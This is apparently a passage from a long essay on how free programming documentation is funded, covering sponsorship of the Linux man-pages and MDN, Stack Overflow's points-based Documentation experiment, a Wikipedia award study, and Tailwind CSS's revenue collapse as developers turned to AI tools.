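When a writer's short grant ends, the project loses what the writer learned. A permanent post keeps that knowledge in the project, but someone has to pay for it every year. The Linux manual pages and MDN Web Docs, the main reference for web developers, are two of the most widely used reference works in programming, and both depend on permanent posts. In each case, a few companies share the cost of documentation that anyone can read for free, and they began doing so only after the previous arrangement had broken down.

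### How the two projects lost their writers

The Linux manual pages, or man-pages, mostly document system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel, and the functions of the C library, which most other Linux software relies on. For example, a programmer who wants a program to open a file can type `man 2 open` to read about the system call that does this.

Andries Brouwer maintained the Linux man-pages for more than nine years and handed them to Michael Kerrisk in 2004. Kerrisk reports in *About Michael Kerrisk* that by August 2021 he had made 196 releases and written or co-written about 440 of the project's roughly 1,060 pages, mostly in his own time. Alejandro Colomar began maintaining the pages in 2020 and continued after Kerrisk stopped.

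According to Google, Colomar started contributing to man-pages after needing precise timing to program robotic arms at university. The kernel had an option that measured time in nanoseconds, but no manual page mentioned it. Colomar worked out how to use it from the source code, then wrote 25 lines of documentation and about 120 lines explaining why they were correct. By then, Colomar no longer needed the documentation. The maintainer's friendly reply encouraged Colomar to send more.

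Colomar then maintained the pages for four years without pay. In September 2024, Colomar told other developers in *Linux man-pages project maintenance* (2024) that he could no longer afford to do this, that the work would stop indefinitely, and that sponsorship offers were welcome. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, commented that companies pay thousands of developers to work on the Linux kernel, but nobody has the job of writing its documentation. Corbet added that many of those developers do write documentation, though their employers usually pay them for other work.

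MDN documents the languages used to write web pages (HTML, CSS and JavaScript) and the functions that browsers offer to programmers. In 2022 Open Web Docs, the organisation that now employs many of its writers, counted over 11,000 pages on the site and 17 million developers visiting each month. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs the site and used to employ a team of writers for it.

In August 2020, Jensen (2020) announced in *An Update on MDN Web Docs* that Mozilla would keep the engineers who ran the site but spend less on technical writing, as part of a wider restructuring. CSS-Tricks, a site for web developers, said more bluntly that Mozilla had laid off the entire writing team. That October, Mozilla's *MDN Web Docs* (2020) described a plan to set priorities with partner companies and get help from outside experts. Mozilla also promised to resume release notes for developers,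 which the cuts had evidently interrupted.

Mozilla also moved MDN's text to GitHub, where anyone could propose a change through a pull request. CSS-Tricks liked the idea but wasn't sure volunteers would be enough. It noted that a similar approach had failed for an earlier site, Web Platform Docs, though MDN already had far more text and readers. In January 2021, Open Web Docs began employing writers with donations from companies, so MDN did not have to rely on volunteers for long.

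### What full-time pay changed

The best evidence on what a paid post achieves comes from an earlier episode in the history of the man-pages. In 2008 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that companies fund to support Linux, gave Kerrisk a fellowship. Kerrisk announced it as the first time the project had had a paid, full-time maintainer. Six months later Kerrisk compared the results with the preceding three and a half years on the project's blog, Linux man-pages (2008):

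| | Mostly unpaid, from November 2004 | Paid, from May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar weeks | 185 | 28 |
| Kerrisk's working time | About 45 weeks | About 25 weeks |
| Recorded changes | 3,610 | 1,852 |
| New pages | 93 | 56 |
| New pages by Kerrisk alone | 52 | 50 |
| New pages by other people alone | 22 | 4 |
| Average number of contributors per week | 2.8 | 5.9 |

The project gained new pages four times as fast per calendar week as it had before Kerrisk was paid, but it gained about two pages per week of Kerrisk's work in both periods. Pay gave Kerrisk more hours without making each hour more productive, as one would expect if the maintainer's time is the bottleneck. The 45 weeks are Kerrisk's rough estimate, so the match could be partly luck. Still, the money produced documentation at once because Kerrisk already knew the subject.

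Kerrisk was disappointed that the paid position did not lead other people to write more new pages. But twice as many people contributed each week, mostly with bug reports, suggestions and corrections to existing pages. Kerrisk thought people are more likely to report a mistake when someone is there full time to deal with it. The increase may also have come from a note on how to report errors, which Kerrisk had started adding to every page in December 2007.

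Before the fellowship, kernel changes sometimes waited months or even years for a manual page. During it, most had a page almost as soon as they appeared. Kerrisk tested new system calls while documenting them, found several bugs before they reached users, and got the developers of one proposed function to drop an argument that it probably didn't need. Updating the pages on mathematical functions led to about 35 bug reports. Finding these problems helps people who never open the manual, so counting pages undervalues the work.

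Colomar's paid work is harder to measure, because nobody has published a similar comparison. Colomar resumed on 1 November 2024 under a 12-month contract through the Linux Foundation, funded by several companies. In *Celebrating the Second Year of Linux Man-Pages Maintenance Sponsorship*, the foundation says the first year's work included documenting nearly all recent changes to two major standards, one for the C language and one for Unix-like systems. It also lists clearer descriptions of how to call each function, tools for comparing versions of a page, and fixes to the kernel and to a compiler. The foundation was praising a programme it runs, but the project's release notes support much of the list.

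Those release notes also show why the number of new pages is a poor guide to how much new text was written. Version 6.17, announced in February 2026 (Colomar, *man-pages-6.17 released*), split one long page on the internet protocol into more than 30 shorter ones. This probably makes a particular option easier to find, but most of the text already existed.

### Finding the pages that nobody wrote

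Most evidence about the shortage of documentation concerns pages that exist and have gone out of date. Open Web Docs found a way to count missing ones. Browser makers usually document a new feature when they release it, but if they don't, often nobody takes it up later. In 2024 Open Web Docs built a tool that lists these gaps. Its method was roughly this:

1. Start from a catalogue of the features that browsers offer, which also records the browsers that support each one.
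2. Check whether MDN has a reference page for each feature.
3. Sort the missing pages by how many browsers support the feature and for how long. A feature counts as "widely available" once all the main browsers have supported it for two and a half years.
4. Write the pages for the most widely available features first.

The tool found 600 widely available features without a page. Open Web Docs reported that its staff and volunteers had written 591 of the missing pages by the end of 2024, with a few still awaiting a final check. The other nine all concerned WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. In its report on 2025, Open Web Docs puts the total at over 650 and says the project also covered features that had only recently reached all the main browsers. That total almost certainly includes the earlier 591.

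MDN had been missing hundreds of pages about features that every major browser had supported for years, although it is among the most popular documentation sites in the world and browser companies had been helping to write it. Volunteers could have written these pages at any time, but it took paid staff to list what was missing and work through it. One volunteer, Yash Raj Bharti, did write many of the pages on graphics.

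The method works because browser features form a finite list. A maintainer could list any library's functions, such as `load_table`, in the same way, but couldn't list the tutorials and explanations the library needs without finding out what users are struggling with.

### Paid writers and occasional volunteers

Most of MDN's contributors are still volunteers. In 2025, 723 people changed its text, of whom 558 made one change, 132 made between two and nine, and 33 made ten or more. The one-time contributors made 558 of the year's 3,158 changes, and the middle group made between 264 and 1,188. The 33 regular contributors, who include paid staff, therefore made between 45% and 74% of the changes.

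Some of the regulars are unpaid. Joshua Chen, a good example of Steven Weber's outliers, made 400 changes in 2025. Open Web Docs had described him as a volunteer in 2024. Its whole staff made 316 changes in 2025, which was 10.0% of the total and more than any other organisation contributed.

The figures from Open Web Docs' annual reports show how the work has changed:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
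| Changes to MDN's text | 8,231 | 3,907 | 3,158 |
| Share made by Open Web Docs | 14.7% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Contributors | 1,693 | 918 | 723 |
| Contributors with one change | 1,293 | 708 | 558 |
| Share of reviews by Open Web Docs | 60% | 27% | 14% |

About three-quarters of contributors made a single change in each of these years. Their corrections are useful, but someone has to check every one. In 2022 Open Web Docs did 4,831 reviews of volunteers' changes, two-thirds of the total. It had four full-time writers and one part-time, so each did roughly 1,000 reviews. Permanent writers can do this work, which one-time volunteers can't, and they get better at it with time.

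Paid staff also create work that suits volunteers. In 2022 Open Web Docs decided to modernise the JavaScript examples on MDN, many of which used practices that programmers now avoid. The project began at a conference, where about 20 people, most of whom had never made a pull request, removed an outdated keyword from 254 pages. Staff then wrote a code standard and divided the updating into small tasks. More than 20 volunteers submitted over 200 pull requests, and together with the staff they updated most of the 16,332 examples. Open Web Docs says the project would certainly not have happened without its employees.

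The updating was easy to share out because the staff had written precise rules, and each person could update a page without knowing what anyone else was doing. The guide to Fetch, a function that web pages use to request data, needed a different approach. Someone reported that MDN did not list some of the errors that could occur. Explaining them required a passage on how data arrives in pieces, but the guide had nowhere sensible to put it because contributors had been adding to the page for years without considering how the parts fitted together. Open Web Docs' staff reorganised the guide, added the explanation and then corrected the reference pages. Catalyst Cooperative wanted this kind of structural work from its grant but mostly didn't get it.

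The man-pages have fewer people to share the work. Colomar made 474 of the changes in version 6.17. Seth McDonald made 125, mostly about the history of each function and the standards that include it, and the next most active contributor made four. Since that release the project has also banned contributions made with AI, so AI can't make up for the shortage of people.

Kernel developers could write more of the manual pages themselves. In the comments on LWN's *Man pages maintenance suspended* (2024), a contributor to Landlock, a kernel security feature, explained why many don't. Developers wrote notes in the kernel's own files, waited for a stable release and then converted the notes into a manual page, but by then most had moved on to newer features. When the contributor asked a group of other kernel developers how they coped, it turned out that they hadn't been writing manual pages. Colomar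 replied that developers didn't need to wait, and that some already sent the page for review alongside the code, which the contributor hadn't known was possible.

When Colomar stopped, people offered to help, but their offers did not amount to a replacement. One was from a writer who had spent five years improving the documentation of the Ruby programming language but would have needed well-informed reviewers. Kerrisk commented that Colomar was the only person he had seen in more than 15 years of maintaining the pages who could seriously have taken over. People who can fix a page are fairly common, and perhaps so are people who can write a good one, but a maintainer of this manual must also be able to read the kernel's source code and tell its developers that they have made a mistake.

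### Why a few large users pay

Suppose that employing a full-time maintainer for a year costs a company the same as 1,700 hours of its programmers' time. If the company employs 5,000 programmers and the maintainer's work saves each of them half an hour a year, it gains 2,500 hours. It would then be worth the company's while to pay the whole salary itself, as in Olson's privileged group. If three such companies split the cost, each pays the equivalent of about 570 hours. A programmer working alone also gains half an hour, and has no reason to pay more than that time is worth.

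This description plausibly fits the three companies that renewed their sponsorship of the man-pages: Google, Meta and Hudson River Trading, a firm that trades on financial markets by computer. Google says that many of its systems rely on the manual. The sponsors are also few enough to sign one contract and see whether the others are paying, which thousands of smaller users could not arrange.

But these companies had the same reasons to pay between 2020 and 2024, when none of them did. While Colomar worked for free, a sponsor could gain only the difference between a part-time volunteer and a full-time employee, which is hard to see from inside a large company. Colomar had mentioned looking for a programming job in his emails for almost a year, and nothing came of it. He had a contract within two months of the announcement that the work had stopped. A commenter on LWN's *Funding restored for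 man-page maintenance* (2024) concluded that the only method that works is to stop, wait for a big company to ask for support, and hold out for money.

Kerrisk's experience fits this reasoning. When the Linux Foundation's money ran out in early 2009, Kerrisk told kernel developers that earlier attempts to find more had brought in only a little from Google. Kerrisk changed the project's official status from "Supported", the kernel's term for work that someone is paid to do, to "Maintained", and warned that it might soon become "Orphan". Kerrisk then continued, mostly unpaid, for another 12 years, and no company needed to step in. Two cases can't establish a rule, and many companies had become more worried about neglected open-source software by 2024. Stopping also works only for someone whose absence matters to a company with money, and the maintainer of an obscure library could stop without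 any company responding.

Colomar commented in November 2024 that Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, still firmly opposed contributing money. But by January 2025, when Colomar announced the first release under the contract, Red Hat was one of the five listed sponsors. Colomar thinks users should choose to pay more than the minimum, which for free software is nothing, because otherwise good suppliers give up. Colomar lives in Aldaya, a Spanish town that had just suffered severe floods, and compared paying extra to giving local shops money to reopen. Another commenter objected that a listed company answers to its shareholders and can't pay out of generosity. A third replied that directors have a lot of freedom to argue that such spending benefits the company.

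Companies have a more specific commercial reason to fund MDN. A browser maker gains little from a new feature until web developers use it, and they need to know how it works in every browser. Open Web Docs tells sponsors that a shared, neutral reference saves each of them the cost of maintaining a separate site. Open Web Docs' largest sponsors in 2022 were Google, which makes Chrome, and Microsoft, which makes Edge. An engineer on Google's security team said that developers were slow to adopt some of the web's security features because the features are complicated, and that better documentation could help. That team gave $20,000 towards the security pages in 2024.

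In 2022 the top tier of sponsoring members also helped govern Open Web Docs and set its priorities, a benefit that other readers didn't get. This is one of Olson's selective incentives, and it carries the risk that sponsors' favourite subjects will come first. Open Web Docs says it sets priorities by what web developers worldwide need, and anyone can propose a project. Still, earmarked money has paid for security guides and a catalogue of browser features, and nobody seems to have offered a similar sum for other work, such as beginners' tutorials.

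Even with these advantages, it is hard to raise money for documentation. Companies that want to support the open-source software they use can begin by listing the components their programs need to run. As Open Web Docs points out, MDN isn't on such lists, because programs can run without documentation.

Mozilla instead tried selling extra features to readers. MDN Plus, a subscription launched in 2022, lets people customise how they use the site, while the documentation stays free. Mozilla said at the time that it pays for the site, its engineers and some writers of its own, that Open Web Docs pays its writers from donations, and that no money passes between the two. Mozilla keeps the subscription revenue, but said it was looking into ways to put some of it into open-source projects that contribute to MDN. Subscriptions avoid the free-rider problem because Mozilla can withhold the extra features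 from people who don't pay. But they can fund the writing only if enough readers want those features, since the text is free.

### What happens when a sponsor withdraws

The man-pages have already lost two sponsors. In October 2025 Colomar listed five and said that talks about renewal were under way. By February 2026 Adfinis and Red Hat were no longer sponsors. The remaining three guaranteed maintenance until 31 October 2026, and Colomar wrote that the project needed more money to continue beyond that date. The project's "bus factor", the number of people who would have to disappear before it stalls, is about one. Colomar called the bus factor quite worrying and wanted a couple of co-maintainers. The April 2026 release listed the same three sponsors, and in June Google wrote that it was proud to sponsor the work. Neither Colomar nor the companies appear to have announced an extension since.

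If the money does stop, the effects will probably be gradual. A commenter on LWN argued in 2024 that the suspension was not an imminent disaster, since Debian, Red Hat or the GNU project, which maintains the C library, would most likely take over some of the work. Other documentation would survive too, including the published standards, although these don't cover Linux-specific features. The existing pages would stay online but slowly go out of date, and nobody would tell kernel developers when a new function lacked a page.

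Payroll is the only significant expense at Open Web Docs, so losing a sponsor means losing a member of staff. It employed four full-time writers and a part-time contractor in 2022. In 2024 it let a full-time team member go, which left two writers, a contractor for its data on browser support, and a director. It parted with a part-time team member in 2025, and three people now seem to remain. Over the same period its yearly spending fell from $777,000 to $664,000.

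Open Web Docs argued in 2022 that spreading responsibility among several companies reduces the risk to the project and makes the funding last. But Google and Microsoft accounted for $500,000 of the $550,000 in commitments it reported for 2023. If either company left, the project would probably lose at least one full-time post. Companies in one industry also tend to cut back at the same time, and Open Web Docs described 2024 and 2025 as difficult years for open-source funding across the sector. Since 2023 it has added money from outside the industry, through the German government's Sovereign Tech Fund, which committed €220,000 for security documentation over 2025 and 2026.

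Open Web Docs expects to raise about $460,000 in 2026 from commitments and other fundraising, including $10,000 in small donations, and to spend about $600,000, which leaves a gap of $140,000. Its forecast names Microsoft, Igalia (a software consultancy that works on browsers) and the German government's agency as funders, but not Google, which was a top-tier member in 2025. Open Web Docs doesn't explain why, and Google may have been late to commit or may have joined since.

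Open Web Docs also expected to fall more than $100,000 short in 2025, but it found new grants, cut a position, and ended the year having raised about $662,000 and spent $664,000 on payroll. The gap forecast for 2026 is a little larger, and there are fewer positions left to cut. Individuals donated in all but one week of 2025, but the total of about $10,000 pays for the team to attend one meeting a year.

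The loss of staff hasn't stopped MDN so far. Its main repository is still among the ten most active on GitHub, and other maintainers have taken over many of the reviews that Open Web Docs used to do. But the number of changes to its text fell by 62% between 2022 and 2025, and the number of contributors fell by 57%. The loss of staff may have caused some of this, because volunteers had fewer organised projects to join and fewer people to answer them. Work to modernise the code examples also made 2022 unusually busy, and developers who now ask AI tools their questions visit fewer pages where they might notice a mistake. The annual counts don't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

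## Stack Overflow Documentation, where volunteers were paid in points

Projects that pay their writers depend on sponsors, who can leave. They could avoid depending on sponsors if volunteers wrote documentation for a reward that costs almost nothing. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, tried this between July 2016 and August 2017. It already gave points, called reputation, for good answers, and it offered the same points for writing documentation. WP Tavern's *Stack Overflow Documentation is Now in Beta* described the launch as a test of whether recognition could attract people who would not otherwise write documentation.

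### How Documentation worked

Stack Overflow's new section, Documentation, was meant to hold general reference and teaching material. The site turned away a lot of this material because its questions worked best when they concerned a real problem in the asker's own code, as Stack Overflow (2016) explained at the launch. Documentation grouped its pages, called topics, under the nearly 50,000 tags that already labelled the site's questions, according to InfoQ's *Stack Overflow Launches Documentation Beta* (2016).

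A topic consisted mostly of examples. One on `load_table` might have grown like this:

1. A user requests a topic on loading tables, or someone starts one unprompted.
2. A volunteer proposes an example, such as three lines of code that load a file with semicolons.
3. Other users review the proposal and accept or reject it.
4. Someone else proposes a second example or corrects a word in the first, and users review that too.
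5. Readers vote, and the most popular example usually rises to the top.

Users did the reviewing, so Documentation didn't depend on the maintainers of each piece of software, although developers from Microsoft, Dropbox and other companies agreed to take part. Stack Overflow tested reviewers with fake junk edits and stopped those who failed from reviewing.

By 2017, the main rewards on the two sides of the site were as follows:

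| Event | Points for the contributor |
|---|---|
| A reader votes for an answer | 10 |
| A reader votes for a question | 5 |
| A reader votes for a documentation example | 5 |
| Reviewers approve a change to documentation | 2 |
| An answer that links to the contributor's documentation gets its first vote | 5 extra |

Until 2010, Stack Overflow awarded 10 points for a vote on a question. It halved the amount to encourage good answers, as its *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) explains. Users with enough points gain new powers on the site. Users also earn badges, which Jeff Atwood, one of the founders, modelled on the achievements that Xbox players display to one another.

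### What users objected to

Many users expected Documentation to ruin the reputation system by awarding points for trivial edits. They had some reason to worry, since the launch post encouraged small edits and promised recognition to more people. Jon Ericson, then the company's community manager, conceded in *Documentation was no PED* (2017), a post on the personal blog The Puppet Race, that the points were broken on launch day.

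Shared authorship is part of the problem. An answer usually has one main author, who receives the points when somebody votes for it. If ten people have worked on an example, the site must either reward all ten, including one who only corrected a comma, or decide whose work counted. People also try to cheat for points on the question-and-answer side. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, wrote programs to detect suspicious gains in reputation, and found that Stack Overflow had reduced the scores of about 60–80% of the users the programs flagged.

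Ericson's own experience was that points for documentation were too hard to earn. Ericson set out to collect 1,000 points by contributing to Documentation, wrote all or most of 11 examples and edited two more. In two months, readers voted for one of them. Ericson's points from Documentation came to 80:

- 60 came from votes for answers that linked to Ericson's documentation.
- 20 came from approved changes.
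- 5 came from the one vote for an example, and the site later deducted 5 because a source of points had disappeared.

The 13 examples therefore earned about two points each, before the deduction, while one vote for an answer earned ten. Ericson reached 1,000 points anyway, mostly by answering questions. This is one person's tally, but it probably doesn't overstate the problem, because Ericson worked for the company and had been excited about Documentation.

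Other objections concerned the purpose of the site's new pages. Tom Johnson, a technical writer, argued in *Why Stack Overflow's Documentation effort failed* (2017) that the pages largely repeated official documentation, and that someone creating an Android project would sooner consult Android's own site. Some members of Write the Docs, a community of documentation writers, thought the company had never communicated a clear vision, and others thought a site built around problems and solutions was a poor place to fill gaps in official pages, according to O'Brien (2017), in *Write the Docs Newsletter*.

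The name may have added to the confusion. The company almost called the section "Stack Overflow Examples", but chose "Documentation" to avoid explaining that it served the same purpose as documentation. Yet a collection of popular examples isn't a complete reference and doesn't lead a beginner through the subject as a tutorial does.

### Why the company closed it

In a review of the previous year on the company's blog, Ericson (2018) wrote that Documentation was "still a good idea" and a huge opportunity, but that the company's real strength was questions and answers curated by its users. Ericson wrote that the most important lesson was to communicate with users early and often.

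According to the review, businesses had shown a lot of interest in paying for private question-and-answer sites, and the company had lost a number of staff in what Ericson called strictly a business decision. Documentation was therefore competing for money and programmers with a product that customers wanted to buy. Its closure shows that the company saw better uses for its resources, but a project with less pressure on its budget might have continued. Some members of Write the Docs thought the return was too low to justify carrying on, while others thought the company had stopped before Documentation had time to catch on.

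### Why the same points sustained answers

Points worked well for questions and answers, which kept the site busy for years before ChatGPT began to answer many of the same questions. Joel Spolsky, then the company's chief executive, explained how documentation differs in *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams* (Joel on Software, 2018). People who write documentation hope that it will help someone one day, whereas people who answer a question help someone immediately and can stop as soon as the asker marks the problem as solved. Spolsky was advertising a paid question-and-answer service and comparing it with companies' internal wikis, but the argument applies to Documentation too.

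Suppose a user asks why `load_table` has put a whole file into one column. An expert can reply in two minutes that the file uses semicolons and that the user should set `separator=";"`. The expert can tell from the question what to explain and in how much detail, and the asker will almost certainly look at the reply and may well vote for it. An expert who writes a page about separators has to guess what readers need. In Stack Overflow's *How Stackers ditched the wiki and migrated to Articles* (2020), Tom Limoncelli, who ran an engineering team at the company, called spending hours on a page and getting no feedback "black hole syndrome".

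Points can't make up for a lack of readers, because the site awards most of them when a reader votes. Ericson said Documentation failed because almost nobody voted for examples, but couldn't tell whether the examples were unhelpful or nobody had seen them.

Documentation did try to connect writers with people who needed a topic explained. Ericson found a request for a topic on how programs written in Ruby, a programming language, should read the options that a user types after the program's name. The official page offered a few examples, with a note that these should be enough. Ericson knew almost no Ruby and wrote the topic as a way to learn it, as described in The Puppet Race's *Learning Ruby by Writing Documentation* (2017). Ericson then searched for questions on the same feature, and noticed and corrected mistakes in the new topic while answering them. This earned 37 points in one day.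 The work was worthwhile for Ericson, as it is for bloggers who write to learn. But Ericson doubted that the topic would help anyone who didn't already understand such options, and a later addition to Ruby made one of the topic's examples out of date.

But the lack of a waiting reader can't be the whole explanation. Nobody asks for most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers write them without earning points. Johnson mentions research by Benjamin Mako Hill, who also co-led the measurement of underproduction in Debian. It suggests that Wikipedia attracted contributors partly because everyone already knew what an encyclopedia was. Documentation asked volunteers to write in an unfamiliar format that put examples before explanation. Johnson also thinks contributors found it more intimidating to write the single authoritative page on a subject than to offer one of several answers to a question.

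Johnson goes too far in concluding that volunteers on any platform won't do more for documentation than fix typos and broken links. Johnson's reason is that Stack Overflow had the best chance of making volunteer documentation work, but members of Write the Docs named Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, as projects where it works well. They also named OpenOffice and Mozilla, which tried relying on volunteers and eventually hired writers. They think volunteers do best when a project plainly values documentation, describes in detail what it needs and perhaps has its own writers review the results. MDN's modernised JavaScript examples fit this description, since paid staff wrote the rules and volunteers did much of the updating.

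Stack Overflow's question-and-answer site and Documentation make a useful comparison because they had the same owner, the same kind of points and many of the same users. But Documentation had to compete with official pages, gave half as many points per vote and started with a faulty points system. Its failure shows that points were not enough under these conditions, and it is hard to say how much each condition contributed.

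### Gallus's experiment with awards on Wikipedia

An experiment can separate the effect of recognition from everything else by giving it to some people at random. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, did this on the German-language Wikipedia, where many newcomers stop editing soon after they start. From September 2012 to July 2013, she repeated the same steps every month:

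1. A program found everyone who had edited an article for the first time in the previous month, about 3,000 people.
2. It kept those who had contributed at least twice, with at least five days between their first and last edits, and whom Wikipedia had not blocked. About 500 remained.
3. The experimenters checked these accounts individually and removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, among others. About 370 remained.
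4. Gallus chose 150 of them at random to receive an award called "Edelweiss with Star".

The award was a small picture of a flower and a star, posted with a message on the recipient's discussion page. Recipients' pseudonyms appeared on a list in the Swiss section of the site, and several respected Wikipedia editors publicly backed the scheme. The message said that more than 4,000 newcomers had joined that month, which made the award look highly selective. It didn't mention that chance had decided between the remaining candidates. The award carried no money, and because most editors use pseudonyms, it was of little use in a job application.

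After 11 rounds, Gallus compared 1,617 recipients with 2,390 similar newcomers who had received nothing:

| Share of newcomers who | With award | Without award |
|---|---|---|
| made any edit in the next month | 42% | 35% |
| edited an article in the next month | 36% | 32% |
| wrote on a discussion page in the next month | 19% | 13% |
| made any edit in the first three months | 52% | 47% |
| made any edit in months 10 to 12 | 26% | 23% |
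| made any edit in months 13 to 15 | 21% | 20% |

For every 100 awards, about seven extra people were still active a month later, and about four extra were editing articles. Some of the extra activity was probably recipients saying thank you. When Gallus left out edits to the award's page and to people's own pages, the gap in general activity shrank from seven percentage points to five, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap lasted for a year and then became too small to distinguish from chance.

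Gallus offers several possible reasons, including a stronger sense of belonging, a better reputation on the site and the feeling that somebody had noticed the work, but the experiment can't separate them. About 6% of recipients copied the award or a badge for it onto their personal page, so at least a few wanted others to see it.

Gallus also warns against relying too heavily on a single surprising result. She calculates that someone who had thought there was a 5% chance that such awards work should now put it at about 51%, and someone who had started at 35% should put it at 91%. Similar experiments have had mixed results. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave barnstars, informal tokens of thanks, to some of the most productive editors on the English Wikipedia who had never had one. According to Gallus, the top 1% of editors responded well, but the rest of the top 10% became no more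 productive, and more of them left. Thanks from a stranger may mean less to someone who has been contributing for years, although Gallus's awards also had the advantage of respected backers.

### What credit can buy

Credit seems able to keep some people contributing once they have started. On MDN, 132 people made between two and nine changes in 2025. If an award worked as well there as in Gallus's experiment, giving one to each of them would keep about nine more people active the following month. That would be a good result for sending some messages, but it would not replace a paid reviewer. The estimate also leaves out everyone who made only one change, because Gallus's experiment excluded such contributors.

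It is less clear whether credit can get a particular page written. Gallus's recipients didn't know the award existed until they got it, and the message didn't ask them for anything, so it rewarded past work without directing future work. Stack Overflow, by contrast, announced in advance how many points each kind of contribution would earn, and Ericson's examples earned hardly any points. A direct test would ask volunteers to write a specific missing tutorial and offer only some of them an award for it.

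However, credit might persuade someone who corrects pages to try writing one. One award recipient told Gallus's team that they had only meant to make occasional corrections, but the award had motivated them to start their first article. Even a small effect of this kind would be valuable, but a single enthusiastic thank-you message is weak evidence for it.

Recognition also seems to work without the career benefits that Lerner and Tirole emphasised. Contributors to scientific Python libraries who feel that documentation earns them too little credit might therefore be more willing to keep writing it if respected maintainers thanked them publicly, even if no employer noticed. But thanks would not give newcomers the knowledge to write a good introduction, or experts the time to write one.

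Projects would also have to use awards sparingly. Gallus points out that an award's value depends on its rarity, and recommends combining awards with personal praise, small gifts and social events. Choosing recipients also takes work. Someone had to look through about 500 accounts a month to give out 150 awards. A small library with a dozen new contributors a month could easily do this, but it might gain less than one extra contributor from each round.

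## Tailwind CSS and documentation that AI reads and writes

Thanks and awards may keep volunteers contributing, but they don't pay salaries. A company can afford to write free documentation if the pages help it sell something else. Tailwind Labs did this for years with Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Then many users began getting their answers from AI, and the company's sales collapsed.

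### Free documentation as advertising

Tailwind lets programmers style a web page with short ready-made names, for example for a colour or a margin. They had to look up many of these names, so they visited the documentation often. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that a sale usually began when a developer searched on Google, landed on the documentation and noticed the company's paid products there.

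The paid products were page templates and components. A single payment of $299, or $979 for a team of up to 25, bought lifetime access to all of them, including later additions (Gooding, 2026, *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*). By 2020 these sales brought in more than $2 million a year, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

This arrangement avoided the free-rider problem because the company needed readers to see the documentation but not to pay for it. Tailwind Labs gained sales when its free documentation improved, so it had a commercial reason to write good pages and keep them up to date.

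On 7 January 2026, Tailwind co-founder Adam Wathan reported that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said revenue had fallen by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. He had laid off three of the company's four engineers the day before.

Wathan made the statement while refusing a pull request that would have added a plain-text version of the documentation for AI tools to read. He expected this version to reduce visits even further. In Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, an interview from later in the year, he said it was frustrating that what was good for users had become bad for the business. A company that depends on visits to its documentation has a reason to make the same information harder to get elsewhere.

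### Why revenue fell, and what happened next

Wathan said that because of AI, fewer people visited the documentation, where they would have found out about the paid products, and fewer needed those products, since AI could produce a menu or a form on request. The lost visits can't explain the whole fall in revenue, which was close to 80% and would have been about 40% if sales had fallen in proportion to traffic. The company was earning only about a third as much per visit as in early 2023.

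AI may be only one of the reasons visitors bought less. Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us, in *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, that AI was a big part of the reason but not necessarily all of it. By 2023 most developers had heard of Tailwind, so there were fewer new customers to win, and existing customers never had to pay again. Free competitors had also appeared, including shadcn/ui, a set of components that uses Tailwind. Joost, in *tailwind paradox*, argues that a company selling lifetime licences to a limited number of developers would have stalled even without AI.

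The timing doesn't settle whether AI caused the decline. Revenue peaked in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, then fell fairly steadily, by about $15,000 a month on Wathan's rough estimate. AI tools were much worse at designing web pages in 2023 than in 2025, so if AI had been the only cause, the decline should probably have sped up. A saturated market would explain a steady fall at least as well. Wathan thinks an annual subscription for teams might have made a substantial difference, though he expected individuals to subscribe, download everything and cancel.

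Within two days of the news of the layoffs, companies including Vercel, Google AI Studio, Gumroad and Lovable had promised to sponsor the project, according to PPC Land's *tech giants rush to sponsor tailwind css after devastating layoffs*. Wathan had struggled to find sponsors before, and some of the new ones had ignored his earlier approaches. The sponsorships soon covered all the company's expenses. The Linux manual pages also found sponsors only after their maintainer announced that the work would stop.

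Wathan doubted that the sponsors would stay. Some had joined during a burst of publicity that made them look good, and he expected sponsorship to be among the first things companies cut when money is short. On 9 September 2026 he announced, in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, that his team would move to Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Tailwind Labs already listed Shopify as a sponsor. The software remains free and the same team maintains it, but the company has closed its paid products to new customers. BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* reports that neither side disclosed the price.

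This is plausibly another of Olson's privileged groups, since Shopify uses Tailwind across its own products. Tailwind also no longer needs its documentation to sell anything, so the commercial reason for keeping it away from AI tools is gone. Nuxt, another web toolkit, had already made this change after Vercel acquired it, when it made its paid components free and published its documentation in a form meant for AI, according to Gooding's article.

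### A model of users who work through AI agents

Tailwind is one company with an unusual business. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, ask what would happen if the same thing occurred across open source. "Vibe coding" means having an AI agent build software with little or no coding by hand. The agent picks the packages, and the user may not know which ones it chose. Their model works as follows:

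1. A developer pays to build a package without knowing how good it will turn out to be. Building costs less when there are more and better packages to build on.
2. Once the developer sees the quality, they decide whether to share the package. Sharing has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and maintenance.
3. Each user chooses a shared package. Better packages attract more users.
4. The user then either works with the package directly, which includes reading its documentation, or leaves this to an AI agent. The more productive agents are, the more users choose them.
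5. The developer earns a reward for each direct user and nothing for a user who works through an agent. The reward stands for sales, consulting work, job offers and the reputation that Lerner and Tirole emphasised.
6. Developers keep starting projects until the reward they can expect only just covers the cost of building.

Suppose 70% of use goes through agents, which by the paper's formula happens when agents are about a third more productive than direct use. Developers then split 30% of the original reward, which can cover the cost of sharing only 30% as many packages. With fewer packages to build on, new projects also cost more, so developers start fewer of them.

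AI also makes software cheaper to build, which has the opposite effect. If only developers use AI, and users still read the documentation and visit the project's website, only the cost of building changes and the result reverses. The figures below come from putting the paper's preferred values into its formulas.

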